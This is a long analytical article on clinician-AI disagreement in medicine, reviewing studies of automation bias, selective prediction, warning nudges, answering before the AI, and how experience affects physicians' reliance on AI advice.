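The two scores also don't show how often MIRA was right when a physician disagreed with it. If one physician had seen all 311 patients and matched the physicians' score, she would have diagnosed 243 correctly, compared with MIRA's 273. If she was right only where MIRA was also right, MIRA alone was right in 30 cases and she alone in none. If the two were never wrong about the same patient, MIRA alone was right in 68 cases and she alone in 38. So when exactly one of them was right, it was MIRA between 64%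 and 100% of the time. Someone who had to always side with the same one should choose MIRA, but at the 64% end that would mean discarding 38 correct diagnoses.

Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced. Current systems may well be more accurate, but that would not make the studies' cases more representative or fix their scoring.

### Which objections apply to routine cases

The most serious objection for routine care is that most of the evidence measures steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and doing those steps better doesn't always make patients healthier. Ranji raises this objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his reply to the *JAMA* essay. He cites a 2026 trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded but had no significant effect on how often treatment failed.

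Primary care handles most routine cases, so the trial is highly relevant. It doesn't refute the essay, because the clinicians kept the final say and may have ignored good advice. But a less favourable explanation is that many common illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, so diagnosing them more accurately makes little difference to the patient.

The objection that cases were simulated or text-only matters more for some tasks than others. An insulin dose depends mainly on numbers that a patient can report, so an AI is at little disadvantage if it can't see the patient. A child's fever is just as routine, but a doctor judges it partly by how ill the child looks.

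Researchers have also tested an AI on simple complaints in virtual urgent care, mostly respiratory and urinary ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even after the researchers had excluded incomplete records. The physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded, so their opinion of AI could have influenced their scores. Withholding an answer may be safest when the AI is uncertain, but a physician still has to handle about one in five of even these simple cases.

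Errors in unusual patients are a weaker objection. Medical Economics notes that a few studies since 2024 found physicians as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features and on a form of irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. The AMA's John Whyte asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Someone who wants the AI's answer to stand only in routine cases can agree with him and leave such patients to physicians. But these patients can be hard to recognise in time. A woman with a cough and mild breathlessness may seem to have an ordinary chest infection when she has a blood clot in her lung. An AI that is highly accurate on chest infections could still harm her if nobody looks for anything else.

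Some critics say patients need human contact. Prasad, an oncologist broadly sympathetic to the essay, agrees but doubts that it always has to come from a specialist, since a nurse or a general doctor could provide much of it. A patient's need for comfort is a good reason to keep people involved in her care, but it doesn't settle whose diagnosis to follow.

Even a common diagnosis can leave a difficult choice of treatment. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, accepts in an article republished by NDTV that an AI's diagnosis may be enough for clear-cut problems. He contrasts these with early prostate cancer, where a man can be treated now or wait and have regular tests. In a study that followed more than 82,000 men for 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whichever option they chose, but the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who waited. Treatment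 can cause incontinence and affect sexual function. An AI could identify the cancer correctly without any information about which of these risks a man would rather take.

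## The view that the work should be divided or the disagreement structured

Unlike the first two views, a third holds that neither the physician nor the AI should win by default. The hospital should decide beforehand who does which task and what happens when their answers conflict. The radiologist with the marked mammogram might have to record her own reading before seeing the AI's mark, or pass a disputed scan to a colleague. She might never open the scans that the AI is confident are normal.

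A good procedure would make physicians less likely to follow wrong advice without making them more likely to reject correct advice. It would also have to be quick enough to use in a busy clinic.

### Separate jobs for the AI and the radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed dividing the work in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They were responding to evidence that AI assistance often fails to make radiologists more accurate. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher. The editorial blames the merging of the two roles for both automation bias and automation neglect, and offers three ways to separate them:

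- **AI first:** the AI does the early part of the job and the radiologist interprets the scan. For example, the AI collects the relevant history from the patient's electronic record before she opens the image.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist starts the diagnosis and the AI does complementary work, such as drafting the report and suggesting follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the hospital sorts cases by complexity and clarity. An AI might clear normal screening results by itself and send only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

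A hospital could switch between these models. Rajpurkar's example is a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching residents.

If the AI summarises the record and the radiologist reads the scan, they will rarely disagree about what the scan shows. But the AI can still mislead her by leaving an earlier cancer out of its summary, and she may not know that anything is missing. That omission could be harder to catch than a false mark on a mammogram, which at least shows her where to look. In the overnight example, the radiologist interprets a chest X-ray that the AI has already reviewed, so the two can still disagree about it.

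Case allocation could save the most time, but no radiologist reads the scans the AI clears, so nobody can override it on those. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and the AI clears 6,000 scans, including three with cancer. If a radiologist would have caught two of those three, the programme loses two detections and saves 6,000 readings. If she would also have needlessly recalled 2% of the healthy women in that group, about 120 women avoid a false alarm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and on whether she reads the other 4,000 scans better with the time saved. If a hospital can predict whether the AI or the radiologist is more likely to be right about a case, it could also allocate cases that way.

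The editorial makes a proposal but does not test it in a trial. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and for a new way of certifying AI systems for clinical use. Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, so he has a commercial interest in how radiologists use AI.

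### Asking what the disagreement is about

Dividing the work won't prevent every disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that the right response depends on why the physician and the AI disagree, so no single rule fits every case.

They imagine a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. PE-TER, an invented AI system that performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to withhold them and watch the patient closely. Studies conflict on whether such small clots need treatment, and guidelines leave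 the choice to the physician.

Pozzi and colleagues apply three existing rules to this case. Under one of them, deference, Dr Parker should follow the AI, PE-TER, because of its record. They object that she and PE-TER have different information. PE-TER can compare the patient with many earlier ones, but Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard about the patient's bad experiences with anticoagulants. They also point out that accuracy is a poor measure of treatment advice, because a treatment decision may have no single right answer.

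Overruling, the rule that the human has the final say, could waste what the AI adds. They complain that the EU's AI Act and similar guidelines leave open when a clinician should overrule the AI. Their example of a harmful override comes from Alton Towers, a British theme park, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system in 2015 and caused a crash that seriously injured five people. They acknowledge that little research exists on patients harmed because someone wrongly overruled a medical AI.

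They also criticize a rule that Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022, under which a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's must ask another physician. A patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and the second physician might suggest yet another treatment.

According to Pozzi and colleagues, all of these rules treat agreement as safe. A physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong, and the AI's support may make the physician more confident in the mistake, which some researchers call false confirmation. A procedure that starts only when the two disagree would miss these shared errors, such as the 40 in the earlier example of 1,000 patients.

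Pozzi and colleagues want the physician to work out where the disagreement comes from rather than follow a rule. She and the AI may have different evidence, weigh the risk of bleeding differently on the same evidence, or have different goals for the patient. Depending on the cause, she could repeat a test, look for more evidence, change a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment.

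The distinction is useful because more evidence can settle whether there is a clot but not how much a patient should fear bleeding. The compromise is less convincing, because a short course could be worse than either original plan if it causes bleeding and also fails to prevent another clot. It therefore needs its own evidence. Many decisions also have no middle option, such as the radiologist's decision whether to recall the woman.

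Some of the paper's criticisms also apply to its own proposal. Repeating a test can delay treatment just as a second opinion can. Without a standard protocol, the physician must use her discretion, which is the paper's objection to rules that let humans overrule the AI "when necessary". The example is also an easy case. The paper describes PE-TER as comparing the patient with people who are stable and generally healthy, despite the patient's kidney disease and history of bleeding. If so, Dr Parker can reject the advice because it rests on the wrong comparison, without a new theory of disagreement.

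For yes/no questions that can wait, the second-opinion rule is easier to evaluate. In the example of 1,000 patients, the physician and the AI disagree in 120 cases and are both right in 840. If a second physician picks the right answer in a share *q* of the disagreements, the number of correct decisions is:

840 + 120*q*

The AI alone gets 920 right, so the second opinion improves on it only if *q* is above two thirds. A colleague with the same training and blind spots as the first physician may often side with her when the AI is right, and so fall below that threshold. If a second review takes as long as the first, the rule adds 12% to the physicians' reading time. The rule can reduce both errors, but only if the second physician judges disputed cases well, and those cases are likely to be harder than average.

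### An AI that stays silent when it may be wrong

Another approach is to keep bad advice from reaching the physician. In selective prediction, the AI withholds an answer that is likely to be wrong and tells the physician to decide alone. Developers usually test this in simulations, which assume that physicians who get no answer will do as well as they would without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated patients in vignettes, written cases based on 45 real people hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none. For each condition, the AI gave a separate prediction and the clinicians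 decided whether to give the standard treatment.

Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the system hid the predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful and displayed a message that it "defers to you". About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. The table covers only decisions about conditions for which the AI's predictions were classed as potentially harmful.

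| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians whose predictions were withheld left 42% of the real conditions untreated, about the same share as those who saw the mostly wrong predictions and 11 percentage points more than clinicians working without AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, which would make these omission errors. However, each of them had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possible reason: the conditions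 the AI did mention came to mind more easily.

This could leave patients worse off, because failing to treat respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily. Withholding the bad predictions also did little for physicians. Seeing them lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points, and withholding them recovered only two. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points and recovered 13. The study was too small to test these differences formally.

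Clinicians who had used decision support before missed only slightly more conditions when the AI was silent than when they worked without it. They may have learned what the silence means, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians.

A real system would probably be worse at choosing which predictions to hide than the researchers, who used the correct diagnoses to find the wrong predictions. It would have to rely on estimates of its uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions made with high confidence and hide more correct ones. The study compared each AI group with the unaided cases, not with the other AI group, so the improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain than the fall from 62% to 50%.

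Selective prediction can stop a physician from following wrong advice, but it can't make her more willing to accept correct advice. If the AI hides a correct answer, the patient loses the benefit just as if the physician had rejected it. The physician must also work out the withheld part of each case herself, so the AI saves her no time there. Clinicians rated these cases slightly harder than the ones they had handled without AI.

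### Warning lights on the AI's advice

An AI can also attach a warning to its answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. Each physician worked through six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a serious error in the advice for three of the vignettes.

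The control group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each piece of advice. Three LLMs produced the ratings. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light is red if the models' average confidence in the advice is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

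Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians with the reminders and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be anything from trivial to large. The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that physicians rejected more of the planted errors. According to the registration, the score combines the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A physician could earn a higher score by explaining the evidence better while still accepting the AI's wrong diagnosis. A single score also doesn't show whether the lights made physicians reject good advice.

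The trial also did not test the accuracy reminder and the lights separately, so either could have produced the benefit. This matters in practice because a reminder is almost free, while the lights require three models to check every answer.

Planted errors may be unusually easy for the models to detect. One of the three models, GPT-5.1, also wrote the original advice. If a model makes a mistake because of a gap in its knowledge, it may well approve the mistake when asked to check it, and the other two may have the same gap. The physician would then see wrong advice with a green light, which could make automation bias worse.

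Looking at a light takes a moment, but rechecking the case when it is red takes longer. If the light is red too often, physicians may start to ignore it, as they do other alarms. The registered plan was about 75 minutes for the six vignettes, or more than 12 minutes each. A physician with less time might notice the warning and still not investigate it.

### Answering before the AI does

In the simplest procedure, the physician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. According to Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines* (2026), W. Michael Brode recommended this in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asked developers to build software that lets physicians answer first. Bihorac, an academic physician, proposes that hospitals test a diagnostic tool before buying it, with the physician and the AI each recording an impression before seeing the other's.

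The aim is to prevent anchoring, and some evidence suggests that the order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect also appeared in physicians and was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not protect physicians in an experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

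The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first made no difference overall, but in the last block those who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The AI was wrong every time in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the group that answered first followed the wrong advice 48% of the time, and the other group 35%.

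The study had only 24 people in each group and its result was the opposite of what the researchers predicted, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is better evidence that writing down an answer doesn't make people stick to it. Participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, but their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they must have abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers fell too, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves when the AI contradicted them. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

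Participants also rejected good advice. In the first block, the AI was right about nine sounds out of ten, and participants averaged 8.1. That means they rejected about 10% of its correct answers if they never caught its one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. A procedure that only made them more sceptical could therefore have hurt their performance in the first block, although it would have helped in the last.

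The experiment was an extreme test. A real AI is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a physician would normally know more about the patient than age group, sex and where on the chest the recording was made. The AI here gave a one-word answer with no explanation, so the result doesn't contradict the Columbia finding about LLMs. Bihorac notes that in a separate trial with written cases, physicians' scores did not differ significantly whether the AI or the physician gave the first opinion.

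Answering first takes more time than a warning light because the physician has to assess every case in full, including the many in which she and the AI agree. Schlicker and colleagues note that it may help her keep her diagnostic skills, but they did not test this.

Her first answers could also help the hospital find a fault in the AI that she can't see. Suppose physicians are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the share of cases in which they disagreed with it would rise from 26% to 44%. One physician might not notice that increase over ten patients, but a hospital that compared thousands of first answers with the AI's could detect it before anyone knew which diagnoses were right.

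## How often physicians follow wrong advice from an AI

Before Qazi and colleagues tested warning lights, they ran a trial to measure how much damage wrong advice does without them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half of the physicians had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

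Three graders who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the diagnostic reasoning, much as in the later trial. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed advice averaged 73.3% and ranked it first in 76.1%.

### What the 14 points measure

The two averages differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is a statistically adjusted fall of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can still end up stronger or face a slightly easier mix of cases. The adjustment estimates what the gap would have been if the groups had matched. Here it widened the gap, as it would if the physicians with flawed advice had otherwise been on course to score 2.4 points higher than the rest.

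Both figures understate the effect of one piece of bad advice, because they average over six vignettes and only three came with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted fall on those with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who read it, their scores on those vignettes fell by about 40 points. Both estimates are rough, because a physician who noticed one planted error might have stopped trusting the sound advice too, which would have lowered scores on the other three vignettes.

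The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If physicians on their own would have scored 75%, the flawed advice lowered their scores by less than two points, and most of the gap comes from the help the other group received. If they would have scored 84%, nearly all of the gap comes from the harm done by the flawed advice.

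Jabbour's team also measured clinicians' unaided accuracy in an earlier experiment, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The 457 clinicians diagnosed vignettes of hospital patients with help from an AI that read the patients' chest X-rays. When the researchers made the AI systematically biased, clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level. When the biased AI explained its predictions, accuracy still fell about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The standard AI's predictions, with explanations, raised accuracy by more than four points. So wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice, as it also did in the team's later study of hidden predictions.

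The Pakistani trial shows that physicians can still follow wrong advice from an AI after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the training as well as the errors.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In response to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. A physician who reads a confident but wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also start looking for evidence that fits it. If they are right, the trial showed that bad information leads to bad diagnoses, and calling this "automation bias" implies a role for the machine that the trial didn't test.

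Testing that claim would take a control group that receives the same flawed text, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. A further group should receive the sound text under the colleague's name, since physicians may simply pay more attention to one source than to the other. The part of the effect that is specific to AI would then be:

(score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right colleague's advice − score with wrong colleague's advice)

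If wrong advice lowers physicians' scores by 14 points whether it is attributed to an AI or a colleague, none of the drop is specific to AI and the critics are right. If the drop is 14 points when the advice is attributed to an AI and six when it is attributed to a colleague, eight points are specific to AI.

This design isolates the effect of the label but wouldn't capture the effect of an LLM's style, because the advice from both sources would be equally well written. Real notes from busy colleagues are often short and hesitant, while an LLM's errors come in polished paragraphs. Measuring the effect of that difference would require another group that reads wrong advice in notes physicians actually wrote.

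The patient suffers the same harm whether physicians are misled by AI advice in particular or by any second-hand diagnosis, but the difference affects what hospitals should teach. If any second-hand diagnosis misleads physicians, they need the habit of checking all of them, and a course on the weaknesses of LLMs would address only part of the problem.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

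In the vignettes, physicians had to find the AI's errors by reasoning. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians direct evidence of the errors by showing them whether patients recovered. Their two online experiments had 223 participants in total.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

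| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug:** share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Working drug:** average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug:** average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians withheld a working drug from 44% of the patients the AI had wrongly labelled less sensitive. They also did not notice that the second drug did nothing.

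Following the labels can produce evidence that seems to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. To detect the error, physicians had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. The second experiment did not produce this misleading difference, since about 21 of 30 patients would recover in each group whatever the physicians did. But to discover that the drug was useless, physicians had to leave enough patients untreated to see that they recovered too, and they treated most of the "highly sensitive" ones.

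The experiment differed greatly from clinical practice. Participants were survey platform users who described themselves as doctors, and they knew nothing about each patient beyond the label. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think most participants probably assumed it had been validated. If so, it was not absurd to give the label more weight than a few dozen outcomes.

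The study lends some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The same team had earlier run the task with ordinary internet users, without attributing the labels to an AI, and had found the same pattern. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitude to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Perhaps people follow an official-looking label regardless of who attached it. But the earlier study had different participants as well as different wording, so it can't replace the missing control group.

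### Errors that nobody planted

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI and the errors it actually made. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again while seeing the AI's estimates. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

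The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA sequencing needs. Doctors use this sequencing to choose cancer drugs. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above 25% when it is really below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

In 560 assessments with AI, experts crossed the 25% line toward the AI's answer 67 times, 29 times to the right answer and 38 times to the wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the expert could not have switched from a right answer to a wrong one by following the AI. The chance that an expert with the right answer follows wrong AI advice must therefore be higher than 7%.

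More than half of the switches did harm, but the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Both results can hold because most improvements don't move an estimate across the line. If the truth is 28% and an expert moves from 40% to 30%, she is ten points closer but still on the same side. If the truth is 27% and she moves from 26% to 24%, her error grows by only two points, but she ends up on the wrong side.

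Experts made a harmful switch 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates missed by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

On average, the experts moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. This is some evidence that advice sways people more when it comes from a machine, but the tasks and participants differ too much for a firm conclusion. Moving halfway towards a good independent adviser's estimate is also often sensible.

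Some of the 67 switches might have happened without AI. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who sees the same image again after two weeks may well give a different number. No group repeated the task without AI to measure how often that happens.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the rest, it also produced diagnoses but didn't show them to the doctor.

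When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The first figure alone overstates the assistant's influence, because most of those errors would have happened anyway. The best estimate of that influence is the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant (P = .09).

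The researchers chose hard cases, which can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way. Doctors still included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant, in 74.6% of consultations compared with 62.3% without it. The unassisted doctors had no reference works to consult, so the comparison favors the assistant. One of the three authors is also affiliated with the company that makes it.

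### How far experience protects

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on the effect of experience, which Sánchez includes in his review. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

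| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. We can't tell from these figures how the radiologists would have graded those mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy may not be due to the advice.

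Physicians fared better in a much larger study from 2026. Xuhai Xu of Columbia University and colleagues asked nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, to diagnose skin conditions from images. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw an LLM's written explanation or pictures of similar conditions, according to Digital Health Insights. The written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, Columbia DBMI reports. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

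Xu's explanation is that experts can test the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. But the physicians' steady accuracy doesn't prove that they tested the reasoning, because someone who ignored the AI completely would be just as accurate when it was wrong. The physicians were also less resistant to wrong advice when the AI answered first.

Other results fit Xu's account. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI was measured from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. An expert with more than 15 years in the field would therefore rely on the AI about 0.18 less than one with under five. Doctors in Vinas's experiments, by contrast, made the same error as the internet users tested before them. They were treating an invented disease with an invented drug,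 so they could not use their experience to check the label.

Much of the disagreement between the studies may arise because experience protects a physician only when she knows enough about the particular problem to see that the advice doesn't fit. A senior cardiologist would then have little protection against wrong advice about a rash. An experienced physician who relies less on the AI may also discount its good advice.

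Less experienced staff aren't always misled either. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 94 radiographers and radiography students reading X-rays of arms and hands. The AI got only 12 of 21 examinations right. Its feedback still improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read images that contained an abnormality.

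### Doses that were plainly dangerous

Physicians resisted bad advice best in a simulation where following it could have killed the patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the doses. Afterward, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI if it were about to give its own doses automatically.

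For two of the six patients, the researchers had written an unsafe recommendation with an extreme dose. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts those for which physicians only asked for a senior opinion. Physicians would not have stopped about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and for about six of those they would not have asked for help either.

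In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, and succeeded 5% of the time. The AI had made its recommendation before the physician announced a decision and the nurse spoke afterwards, so this result isn't evidence that people resist human advice more than an AI's.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to reject than those in the vignettes. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of physicians who stopped them. Participants knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. They were under no time pressure, and the question about stopping the AI prompted them to think about danger.

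The eye-tracking results suggest that physicians recognized the error from the size of the dose. The 19 physicians with usable recordings glanced at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the monitor or the chart, where they might have learned why it was unsafe. They might not have noticed a moderately wrong dose.

Physicians who refused the AI's dose could also still be influenced by it. The researchers measured how far each physician moved from the first dose towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between them. That share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a physician starts at 0.2 units and moves a quarter of the way to the AI's figure. If the AI recommends 0.3, her new dose is 0.225. If it recommends 1.0, her new dose is 0.4, which is twice her first dose and could be too high even if she rejected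 the AI's.

### From planted errors to the clinic

In these experiments, the AI was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six vignettes and two of six patients in intensive care. Hospitals would not buy a system that failed so often. Researchers plant many errors because they would need very large studies to measure the effect of rare ones. With an error rate of 2.5%, a set of 40 mammograms would contain one mistake.

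These experiments can estimate what physicians do when the AI is wrong, but not how often patients are harmed. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *g* the share of those in which the physician would have been right alone, and *f* the share of those in which she gives up her right answer. In 1,000 cases, the number of errors caused by following the AI is:

1,000 × *e* × *g* × *f*

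If *g* is 60% and *f* is 40%, an AI that is wrong in half of cases causes 120 errors, while one that is wrong in 5% of cases causes 12. A hospital therefore can't use the average score from an experiment full of planted errors to decide whether to switch the AI off.

The AI's error rate also changes how much experience seems to matter. In Dratsch's experiment, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the figures in the table imply overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and 71% for very experienced ones. If only 5% had been wrong, and radiologists had responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, accuracy would have been about 77% and 80%.

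Physicians who see an AI fail in half the cases may become suspicious, so experiments could underestimate how readily they would follow a system that is nearly always right. However, participants in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice even a steep decline in the AI's performance. The type of error also matters, because researchers may plant mistakes that are more obvious or more convincing than real ones.

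Studies of accurate systems with natural errors find much less harm from wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. In 5,264 readings with AI, 477 diagnoses (9.1%) went from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. Only 12 of those 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

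Gains outnumbered losses by about 15 to one in that trial, while in Rosbach's experiment harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. The lung pathologists may not have been any better at spotting errors; they may simply have had fewer errors to follow if their AI was more accurate. The 0.6% is also a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 100 readings, pathologists adopted its error in 12% of them; if it was wrong in 400, they did so in 3%.

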